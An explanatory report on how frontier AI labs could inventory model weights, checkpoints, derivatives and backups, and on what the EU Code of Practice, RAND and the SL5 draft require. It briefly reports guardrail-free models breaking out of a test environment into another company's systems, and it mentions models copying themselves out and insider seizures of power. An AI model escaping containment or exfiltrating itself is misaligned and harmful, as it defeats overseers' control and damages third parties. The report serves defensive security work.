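# What a frontier AI lab would have to inventory: checkpoints, derivatives, backups and reproducible recipes

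## What a model is as a thing to be guarded

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its model inventory records which models it has, in which versions, on which machines and in whose care. The inventory matters for security because a lab cannot guard a copy it doesn't know about. It has also begun to matter in regulation, as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a version of it, called a registry. A model inventory is harder to compile than a list of laptops because a model is a set of numbers that can be stored in many places at once, and because people use the word "model" for at least four different things. It is harder still to say whether anyone could show that the inventory is complete.

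### Weights, architecture and training

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), multiplies and adds numbers through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The architecture and the weights define this calculation. The architecture specifies the number of layers, their width and the sequence of operations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in those operations, and a frontier model can have a trillion of them. Engineers choose the architecture before training begins, and training then sets the weights automatically.

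Training finds them. The weights start as random numbers. The computer runs the model on a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted the next token (the loss, *L*), and shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. Practical training algorithms refine this rule and keep some extra numbers for each weight, the optimizer state, in order to do so. The computer repeats the step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of process on a smaller, chosen body of material, for instance to make the model follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, and it changes the weights too. Inference is the use of the finished model: the calculation runs forward and the weights stay fixed. Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs or TPUs that do very many multiplications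 at once.

A lab spends most of the money for a model before the finished weights exist. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, limited its study of lab security to the weights largely because they combine the results of the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. It puts the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but both models are now several generations old. A more recent example is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs.

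Someone who obtains the finished weights skips all of that. According to RAND, they would need only two more things, the architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many staff have to know it, an engineer can remember it, and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the cost of inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or under $5 for about 750,000 words.

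### How large the file is

The size of a set of weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. One trillion parameters, about the stated size of Mistral Large 4, take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits per parameter, called quantization, shrinks the file but reduces accuracy somewhat. Copying the 2 TB version takes about 27 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, a common speed inside a data centre.

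Real files are somewhat larger. Mistral (2026) gives the exact count as 1.05 trillion parameters, plus 1.6 billion in the part that handles images, so the 4-bit version should be about 525 gigabytes (GB). The actual file is about 610 GB (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*), or roughly 4.6 bits per parameter. The chipmaker NVIDIA's description of a 4-bit version of the previous model, Mistral Large 3, probably explains the difference. That file also holds 8-bit scaling factors, and the engineers compressed only some of the weights. Lautier also lists versions by a third party, Unsloth, as small as 233 GB. The smallest is nominally 1-bit but works out to about 1.8 bits per parameter, and there is no public measurement of what the compression loses. The full 16-bit weights are about nine times the size of that file.

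RAND treats the size of a model's weights as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or prevent than a transfer of a few documents. That seems right for a link that normally carries little traffic. Size helps less between two machines inside a laboratory, where staff routinely move whole sets of weights, and quantization reduces the advantage everywhere by making the weights smaller.

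The whole model has to be guarded, even though most of it is idle at any moment. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", which news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains means that its layers contain 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step of the calculation uses four of them plus a shared one. About 52 billion parameters, 5% of the total, are used for any given token, but the next token may use different experts, so a working copy needs access to all of them. Lautier says the 4-bit version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 accelerators, while news.at reports that the examples in Mistral's own documentation use eight GPUs. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the 3,800 used to make the model.

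### Four things the word "model" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a model is one particular file on one disk in one building. If someone deletes that file, the model in this sense is gone, even if copies exist elsewhere.

In a second sense, the model is the pattern of numbers that many files share, so two byte-for-byte copies in different countries are one model. Engineers check that copies are identical by comparing hashes, short numbers calculated from each file's contents that in practice differ if even one bit differs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends hashing the weights straight after training and keeping the hash in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has tampered with the weights. A hash is good for detecting changes but can't show how many copies exist, because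 every identical copy has the same hash. It is also a stricter test than whether files share a pattern, because the same numbers will hash differently if they are stored in another file format or split across more files.

The third sense is the function the model computes, the mapping from input text to output probabilities. Different patterns can compute the same function, and there is a simple proof. Take a layer that computes W₂ σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is an operation on each intermediate value separately. Now shuffle the order of the intermediate values with a permutation P. The new tables are PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and

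(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

Reordering a layer's intermediate values, along with the weights attached to them, changes the file's hash but leaves every output the same apart from rounding. A layer with *n* intermediate values allows *n*! such orderings. Quantization is much more common and preserves the outputs only approximately. Mistral publishes Mistral Small 4 as an 8-bit file for the best accuracy and a 4-bit file for speed, and warns users to expect lower performance from the 4-bit file on long texts. Whether the two files are the same function depends on how much difference in output one is willing to ignore.

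The last item is the product, which is what a customer reaches under a brand name, with its standing instructions (the system prompt), filters on questions and answers, monitoring and terms of use. A product name does not reliably identify the weights underneath. Mistral opened a public preview of "Mistral Large 4" on 6 October 2026. Three more weeks of training followed, by Lautier's account, and the weights that Mistral published on 29 October scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, where the preview had scored 28%. The same name therefore covered two patterns and, plainly, two functions. Selected partners also have a specialised variant, news.at reports. Before the release, security experts and public authorities were to receive a version with fewer safety restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.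 That could mean different weights or the same weights with some outside filters off, which would be different entries in an inventory.

A hypothetical lab shows how much the four counts differ. It finishes a training run and keeps the 16-bit weights in main storage and in one backup. It also makes a 4-bit version and stores it on the disks of ten servers, which serve two products, a chat assistant and a programming tool. Each later row of the table starts from this situation and adds one event.

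| Event | Files | Patterns | Functions | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 12 | 2 | 2 (1 if small differences do not count) | 2 |
| Someone duplicates the 4-bit file onto a spare disk | 13 | 2 | 2 (1) | 2 |
| Someone fine-tunes the 16-bit weights to stop refusing requests, and saves the result | 13 | 3 | 3 (2) | 2 |
| The laboratory opens an unfiltered service for its staff on the existing servers | 12 | 2 | 2 (1) | 3 |

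The duplicate on the spare disk changes only the first column. Even a careful register of model versions, with a hash and test results for each, would not reveal it, because every entry would still be correct. A register of products would be worse, because it would omit the most accurate version the laboratory owns, the 16-bit weights, which don't serve customers directly.

A security inventory therefore has to count individual instances and record which pattern each one holds. Instances include weights in a machine's memory as well as files. Other senses of "model" are still useful for other purposes, since safety tests are about functions and promises to customers are about products.

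### What exists, and who may use it

An inventory records what exists and where it is, while access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what with it. The two are easy to confuse because both involve lists of names.

A list of a model's authorised users can include people who hold no copy of it and omit people who do. Suppose a researcher queries an unreleased model every day through an internal web page. Her text goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the weights never reach her machine. She would be on the list of users but not on a list of copies and their holders. A colleague who administers the backup storage would be only on the second list. He has a copy that he could lose, duplicate or fail to delete, but he has no account on the internal page and may never have typed a prompt.

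RAND points out that most work with a model does not require the freedom to read out its full weights. A laboratory can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying, so that a large staff can use the model while very few people hold the weights.

Access rules and the inventory can each fail while the other works. Access rules apply to a particular store or service, so even strict rules don't cover a copy on a disk outside it. Even a perfect inventory doesn't stop an authorised person from misusing a copy it lists.

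Publication makes both pointless for the published weights. Once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. But an unpublished variant under the same name still needs guarding.

### The insider with an unrecorded copy

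Much of the interest in inventories comes from worry about people who already work at a lab. Davidson and colleagues describe this worry for AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They expect access to such systems to narrow, whereas wide access would let rival groups keep one another in check. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the biggest threat, and want security measures that hold against even the most senior people. An inventory that an executive could quietly order someone to edit would not meet that standard.

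Laboratories routinely make "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse requests, to find out what a model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that guardrail-free versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). No insider directed the attack, but it shows that versions without the public product's safeguards exist inside a laboratory and can do real damage.

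Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing access to such variants only through interfaces that log and monitor every use, or only when several people approve. They also suggest not making them, or perhaps deleting them after each evaluation. They acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that any fine-tuning could produce a model that departs from its intended rules, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Logging also covers only the requests that pass through the interface. A person with an unrecorded copy and some accelerators could use the model without the laboratory's monitoring or outside filters, and could fine-tune away any refusals that remained in the weights.

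Someone running one copy on four accelerators could do far less than the company in the *AI-Enabled Coups* scenario for 2030, which runs between a million and 10 billion copies on the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. An insider who walked out with the model on a disk would have almost none of that computing capacity, although a hostile government that received the disk might supply some. The people best placed to use an unrecorded copy at scale are those who can also direct the laboratory's own computers, and Davidson and colleagues expect senior figures to have considerable influence over how a laboratory allocates them. The inventory therefore needs to include copies that never leave the building as much as those that do.

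## What current rules and standards ask labs to record

The clearest requirement that a lab list its copies is a single line in an appendix to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Two other documents have shaped how people discuss the same problem. RAND's 2024 study of weight security defined five security levels, and a group called the SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for the highest.

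### A registry of places

Appendix 4.2 of the Code sets six objectives for "unreleased model parameters", each with a standard means of meeting it. Companies that sign the Code commit to these objectives. One is to account for every stored copy of the parameters, and the standard means is a secure internal registry of the devices and locations that store them.

So the objective concerns copies, but the registry lists places. The hypothetical lab from the previous section, with twelve files spread over main storage, a backup and ten servers, would have twelve entries in its registry. If someone duplicates the 4-bit file onto a spare disk, the registry needs a thirteenth entry to stay correct. But it stays correct without a new entry if they make the duplicate on a server that already holds the file, or if a researcher fine-tunes the model to stop refusing requests and saves the result next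 to the original weights.

Keeping only the bare list might not satisfy the Code. In one of its recitals, signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose, and a registry that misses copies would hardly serve the purpose of accounting for all of them. The sensible way to meet that objective is to list every copy under each device, with its hash.

Signatories must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must describe the versions of the model that are on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ. Together with the record of locations, it contains most of what a security inventory needs, but signatories don't have to link the two. To know that server 7 holds the 4-bit version without refusals, a lab would have to combine the records itself.

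### What "stored" and "unreleased" leave out

The word "stored" excludes weights held in memory while a model is running. Other parts of the appendix set rules for those copies but don't require a list of them. A signatory may decrypt parameters only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose contents the rest of the machine and its administrators cannot read.

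A white paper from Anthropic on confidential inference covers this kind of protection for both the model and the customer's data. It describes two ways to extend the protected environment to AI accelerators, either through native support in the accelerator or through a bridge from a protected area on an ordinary processor. Both designs include attestation, a cryptographic proof of which workload is running. A lab that kept those proofs would have a fairly good record of where it had used decrypted weights, although the Code's registry doesn't require one.

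The Code's security duties last until a model's parameters are publicly downloadable or gone. "Unreleased" is therefore most naturally read as excluding only published weights, and a model already on the market through a website or an API still counts as unreleased if nobody outside the lab can download its weights. On this reading, the duties would cover the preview version of Mistral Large 4 and the specialised variant for partners, unless an exemption applied, because Mistral published different weights.

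"Parameters" is the narrowest of the three words. On a strict reading, it excludes training code, data, know-how and the optimizer state that a lab saves with the weights during training. The Code is not quite consistent about this, because its definition of exfiltration also covers a model's "associated assets". A theft might therefore trigger a report even if the stolen item was not listed in the registry.

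### Alerts and encryption

The appendix pairs the registry with access management on every device that stores parameters, and with alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device, meaning one the lab doesn't administer. Such an alert would catch a person moving weights to a private laptop, but not a copy from one of the lab's own servers to another. Anyone who can direct the lab's computers could therefore make an unrecorded copy without setting off an alert. The drafters did consider such people, since Samwald and colleagues include senior management in their definition of insider threats, along with AI models that try to copy themselves out.

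Encryption gives some protection to copies that the registry misses. Signatories are to encrypt parameters in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that holds keys so that ordinary software can't read them out. Someone who finds a forgotten encrypted backup then can't use it without the key. This makes a lapse in the registry less dangerous, but security now depends largely on who can obtain the keys. The appendix has no registry for keys, and a lab that encrypts everything without knowing who can obtain them is little better off than before.

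### How long the duty lasts, and for which models

Commitment 6 of the Code requires a signatory to keep up the security measures for a model until it has made the parameters publicly available for download or has securely deleted them. Withdrawing a product from sale does not end this duty. If a lab retires a model in 2026 and keeps it on an archive disk, the duty still applies in 2036. The lab can only know that the duty has ended if it knows that it has deleted every copy, so it needs an inventory for this as well as for complying in the meantime.

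The duty's only exemption is for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. For these comparisons, the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version, so a lab can test each version separately. For instance, the preview of Mistral Large 4 did worse on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than the weights that Mistral later published. If that one test were a fair guide to their overall capabilities, publishing those weights would have exempted the preview, even though nobody could download the preview itself.

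A single test is usually not a fair guide to whether a model is weaker than the best public one, since it might be worse at programming and better at biology. Commitment 6 has no rule for such mixed results. It is also not obvious that a weaker model is always safe to lose. A checkpoint saved halfway through a training run may well be inferior to a public model at the time, but it may also contain the results of tens of millions of dollars of computation that another developer could build on. The Code calls for security throughout a model's lifecycle and lets signatories phase in the measures as its capabilities grow, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of finished models but did not mean to ignore unfinished ones.

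Each more capable public release can exempt more private models, so the set of weights a lab must account for can shrink without the lab doing anything. A careful lab would still keep its records of exempt models, because it can't compare its models with public ones without knowing which models it has, and it may need the records again if a comparison turns out to be wrong.

Measure 6.2 also gives signatories flexibility. A signatory may replace any listed measure, including the registry, with another that meets the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its Model Report. For example, a lab could argue that it keeps all its weights in one locked facility and controls entry instead of listing the disks.

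### Who has signed, and what the regulator sees

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

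Most of the 28 are not frontier laboratories, and this chapter has little to do with them. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They worried that the law would reach further. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. If the Commission never raises it, many firms well short of the frontier could need a registry of weights, although the exemption for models weaker than a public one would cover some of them.

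The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act began on 2 August 2026. Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office descriptions and keep the registry inside the company. A signatory sends its safety framework within five business days of approving it, and its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, with some room for delay. The report must describe the security measures, the kinds of attacker they are meant to withstand, and how they do so. The AI Office can ask for evidence that a signatory has followed the chapter, and the Code provides for outside security reviews "as appropriate", but it includes no routine step in which an outsider compares the registry with the machines.

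By signing the Code, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have committed themselves to a registry or an equally good substitute. They must therefore account for copies, but the Code doesn't require them to claim publicly that the account is complete. A lab's lawyers would have good reasons not to volunteer that claim.

The reporting rules have a similar limit. After a serious breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, a company has five days to send the AI Office a first report. The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If someone steals a copy the company didn't know it had, that may happen late or never.

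### RAND's security levels

The Code names RAND's study as an example of guidance that a company can measure its security against. RAND based its five security levels on a review of published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then listed attack vectors, or ways of reaching the weights, and kept those with evidence of real use, along with some that most of the experts who commented thought likely or that several knew of but couldn't document. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, and RAND took a rough average of their estimates. Finally, RAND defined the security levels, each with its own set of measures.

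A security level in this scheme describes how strong an attacker a lab could withstand, so it has to account for every copy of a model. All copies contain the same numbers, so an attacker needs only one and will prefer the least protected. If a lab keeps its weights in highly secure storage but a researcher has a duplicate on a workstation, the weights are only as secure as the workstation. Protecting the known copies does little until the lab has found any others or confirmed that there are none.

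The usual solution is to centralise the weights, which also shortens the inventory. A separate guide from RAND includes controls to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices and to isolate that storage from outside access. Both controls implicitly require the lab to know which devices currently hold weights. RAND assumed in its 2024 study that the common uses of frontier models require them to be constantly available online, which limits how far a commercial lab can isolate the weights.

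The least protected copy matters because models have leaked. RAND found that by early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### The draft standard for level 5

The most demanding of the three documents is version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Level 5 means security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft equates such an operation with 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. By comparison, every signatory of the EU Code has to plan for an outside attack by about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

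Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab close to completely automating AI research. They expect such a lab to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their network has no outside connection and could not serve customers over the internet. RAND started from the opposite assumption, that the model would be available to customers. A lab that wanted to use the same model internally and sell access to it would have to keep some copies outside the protected network, and by the reasoning above, those copies would determine the lab's actual level of security.

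The draft's list of things to protect, which it calls critical assets, is longer than the lists in the other two documents. It includes "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass capability thresholds set by the lab, and the research and software an adversary could use to build something comparable. It also includes inputs, because someone could use them to poison a model or plant a hidden behaviour in it, and outputs, because they could help an outsider distil or reverse-engineer the model. RAND's 2024 study acknowledges that research and software matter but leaves them outside its scope, and the Code's registry also omits them.

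Covered models are kept in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that contain only the systems with direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there, so engineers can't write and run code interactively. Operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest internal clearance. Accelerators authenticate with keys built into the hardware. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, which makes sending out a whole model impractically slow. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

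If it worked, this design would make an inventory much easier. The lab would need to know only what was inside a few enclaves and which disks people had carried out of them, rather than search every machine it owned for stray weights. The draft is least detailed on the disks. It specifies encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards", but has no control for logging, labelling or destroying the disks, even though they are the only approved way to move a full set of weights between sites. Training across several sites could require many of them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such training infeasible, and speculate that staff could instead synchronise the sites daily using physical media.

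The draft requires a list of suppliers, a list of approved software, and a record of which version of the screening software checked which incoming data, but it does not require a list of the copies inside an enclave. A lab could therefore follow version 0.1 exactly and still know less about how many sets of weights it had than about where its components came from.

Version 0.1 does not claim to be complete. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, and Thiergart and colleagues write that most controls in existing high-security baselines are also necessary. NIST's catalogue already has controls for storage media and for inventories of system components, but they cover equipment and software in general. Someone would still have to adapt them to the case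 where ten identical servers hold four different versions of a model.

The other gap is that the draft has no separate rule for altered versions of a model, so whether they are covered depends on the capability thresholds. A 4-bit copy of a covered model would probably meet the same threshold as the original. A much smaller model distilled from it might not, and could then be kept outside the enclave. An adapter, the small file of changes that turns a base model into a fine-tuned one, is hard to classify as a model at all. It is also small enough to weaken the case for the bandwidth cap, which, according to the draft, depends on covered models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave.

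The draft's acknowledgments list contributors including the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement. These contributions also do not commit any of the three companies to building a Weight Enclave.

The table shows how the three documents treat each kind of item a lab might list. A document can cover an item without requiring the lab to record it, and only the EU Code has a registry for weights.

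| Item | EU Code, Samwald and colleagues | 2024 study, RAND | SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights in storage | In the registry, by device and location | In scope | In an enclave, if above the lab's threshold |
| Checkpoints from training | Weights in the registry unless exempt; optimizer state not mentioned | Weights in scope; optimizer state outside it | Depends on the threshold |
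| Altered versions | Count as versions of the model; no separate registry entry required | In scope if critical to secure | Depends on the threshold; no separate rule |
| Weights in memory | Outside the registry; rules on decryption and confidential computing | In scope | In an enclave, with hardware protection |
| Backups | In the registry | In scope | No separate rule; encrypted media for bulk transfers |
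| Code, research and know-how | Outside the registry | Outside the scope | Critical assets, but no inventory |
| Inputs and outputs | Tampering checks on training data; output rate limits | Only where they help someone mimic the weights | Critical assets; screening of inputs and a cap on outbound data |

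## Checkpoints: the many saved states of one training run

Most entries in a full registry of weights would probably be checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run that a lab can use to resume training or extract a usable model. A single run can save thousands of them, mainly because machines break and training then has to restart from a saved state.

### Why runs save so often

During training, thousands of accelerators usually work in lockstep. Each computes its part of a step and exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next step until all have finished. When one fails, the whole job stops, and engineers restart it from the last saved state, losing any progress since.

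Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every 2.8 hours. Only 47 of the stops were planned, and about 78% of the others came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

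Larger clusters fail more often. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a way to keep very large runs going, cites evidence that the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Recent figures fit that rule well. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a run on 504 GPUs averaged 56.2 hours between failures, or one failure per 28,000 GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3's rate was somewhat lower, at about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, counting only unplanned stops.

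There is a standard formula for how often to save. Suppose that each save pauses training for a time δ, that the run saves once every T, and that failures come once every M on average. Saving then costs a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and wipes out T/2 of work, which costs a further fraction T/2M. The total is

δ/T + T/(2M),

and it is smallest where its derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), is zero. That gives the Young/Daly formula:

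T = √(2δM).

In the 504-GPU run, a save took between 18 and 31.7 seconds, so the best interval was 45 to 60 minutes. The engineers saved less often, every 81.5 minutes in one phase and every 2.2 hours in another. The 81.5-minute interval made little difference, since they lost 1.82% of the time and the minimum possible was 1.72%. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 30-second save, the formula gives an interval of about four minutes. Some labs already save about that often. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a computing cluster built by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives five minutes as a typical interval.

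### What is in a checkpoint

The simple training rule given earlier moves each weight against its current gradient g, the slope ∂L/∂w. Both Llama 3 and more recent models use a refinement called Adam (strictly, a variant called AdamW), which keeps two running averages for every weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

Here m is a smoothed gradient and v tracks how large the gradients have been, so that weights with large gradients don't take oversized steps. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects m and v during the first steps and shrinks the weights slightly.)

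Most large runs also use mixed precision. The accelerators do the heavy multiplication with 16-bit weights, which is faster, but a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The training program therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and applies the updates to that. For a model with a trillion parameters, the sizes are:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
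|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Smoothed gradient, m | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average squared gradient, v | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Running the model requires only the first 2 TB. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the checkpoint size for a model with 70 billion parameters as 980 GB, or 14 bytes per parameter. Some systems need only 12 bytes because they recreate the 16-bit weights by rounding the 32-bit ones.

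The checkpoint therefore contains the model twice. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses to save its training runs. It classes the 32-bit copy of the weights as optimizer state, and the system saves the model and optimizer in separate files. Someone who deleted the model files but kept the optimizer files could therefore still have the whole model, at higher precision than the version customers use. RAND's study leaves out optimizer state, which is reasonable for m and v, since they can't be used to run anything, but not for a file that also holds the 32-bit weights. An inventory has to classify files by their contents, not their names.

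The rest of a checkpoint is small. It includes the step number, the learning-rate schedule (how η changes over the run), the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the training data. Without the position, a resumed run would repeat or skip some text. Wan and colleagues report that this data-reading state takes up about 1 GB in one configuration. The checkpoint also stores the paths of the source datasets and how much the run samples from each, so a complete checkpoint contains a small part of the recipe as well as the model.

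### How many there are and how long they last

A run that saves every hour for 90 days writes 24 × 90 = 2,160 checkpoints. At 14 TB each, they take up about 30,000 TB, or 30 petabytes (PB). The storage system that Meta used for Llama 3 held 240 PB on 7,500 servers, so this run would fill an eighth of it. Saving roughly every four minutes would produce about 30,000 checkpoints totaling about 430 PB, which would exceed the system's capacity.

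Labs therefore usually delete many of their checkpoints as they go. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the best recent description. The team saved the largest model, which has about 379 billion parameters, about every 250 steps. They deleted older checkpoints as the run went on but kept "milestones", usually one every 5,000 steps. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, took 450,000 steps, which implies about 1,800 saves and 90 milestones. At around 5 TB per checkpoint, the deletions reduced storage from about 9 PB to less than 0.5 PB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends keeping only the last three checkpoints and deleting the rest automatically.

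Deleting a checkpoint from the training cluster may not remove every copy, however. The K2 team also ran a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service, and the handbook recommends a similar arrangement, saving first to a fast local disk and then to shared storage. An inventory needs to record the deletion rule for each location.

ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files, which Wan and colleagues write it must do so that engineers can trace what happened in a run. Its system first saves them on solid-state drives, from which evaluation jobs usually download them soon afterwards, and later moves them to cheaper hard disks without changing the paths by which users find them. This is convenient for researchers, but if a lab compiled the EU Code's registry of devices from file paths, the registry would look correct even after the weights had moved to different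 machines.

A run that saves every five minutes creates and deletes about 2,000 checkpoints between weekly inventories. Recording the rule ("the last three, on this storage system") and keeping an automatic log of saves and deletions makes more sense than listing each checkpoint by hand. The log would also have to cover far more than the flagship run. Over six months, ByteDance's platform ran about 56,000 pre-training jobs and 69,000 post-training jobs on its three most popular training frameworks. Many were small, since the average job used only 6 GPUs under one framework, compared with 301 under another.

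### One checkpoint, thousands of files

A 14 TB state is too large for any one accelerator. Nvidia's H200, which the K2 team used, has 141 GB of memory, so it would take about 100 of them just to hold the state. Engineers split, or shard, the state across machines, and each machine saves its own part.

ByteDance's system splits training across many programs. For each checkpoint, every program writes three files: one for its part of the model, one for its part of the optimizer state, and one for the remaining settings. Some also write files recording their position in the training data. A single metadata file records where to find each piece of each table of weights. Wan and colleagues used the system to train a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. With one program per GPU, each checkpoint would contain nearly 27,000 files, and saving hourly for 90 days would produce 58 million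 files.

An inventory could list files, checkpoints or runs. Files are the most precise unit but a poor choice, because the same checkpoint can become a different set of files whenever a lab wants to load it on a different number of machines, which is called resharding. Wan and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 cases of resharding over six months, 19,844 of them for evaluations, 13,080 for moving a model from one training stage to another, and 1,870 for resuming pre-training.

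ByteDance used to run scripts that downloaded a checkpoint, resharded it (divided it into different pieces) and uploaded the result as a new set of files. The new set contained the same weights under different hashes, so the two sets would look unrelated in a list of files. The newer system reshards the checkpoint while loading it and doesn't need to store a second set. Resharding still puts the weights on other machines, since evaluations run on separate hardware.

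Listing only runs has the opposite problem, because an entry for "the spring pre-training run" would be the same whether the lab had kept three checkpoints or three thousand. The checkpoint is the best unit, as long as its entry records how many files make up a full set and where each full or partial set is. The metadata file is a natural basis for this entry because it already lists the pieces. A registry of devices works less well here, because when a storage system spreads one checkpoint over thousands of servers, the list of devices that hold the model may include nearly every server in the system.

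### Copies in other machines' memory

Saving to a remote storage system can be slow. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, calculated that saving the state of MT-NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, would take 42 minutes at 20 gigabits a second. Their system, GEMINI (unrelated to Google's model of that name), instead keeps the latest checkpoint in the ordinary memory of the training machines. This memory has plenty of room, since one typical machine had 1,152 GB of it, compared with 320 GB on its accelerators.

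In GEMINI, each machine copies its share of the training state to its own memory and that of other machines. If a machine fails, its replacement fetches the lost share from another machine's memory, and uses remote storage only if no copy in memory survived. GEMINI can save after every training step, and it recovers from failures more than 13 times faster than earlier systems. Checkpoints for other purposes, such as debugging, still go to remote storage.

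Users manage the remote checkpoints themselves, but GEMINI manages the copies in memory automatically. Researchers who list everything they have saved could therefore leave out the most recent copy of the model.

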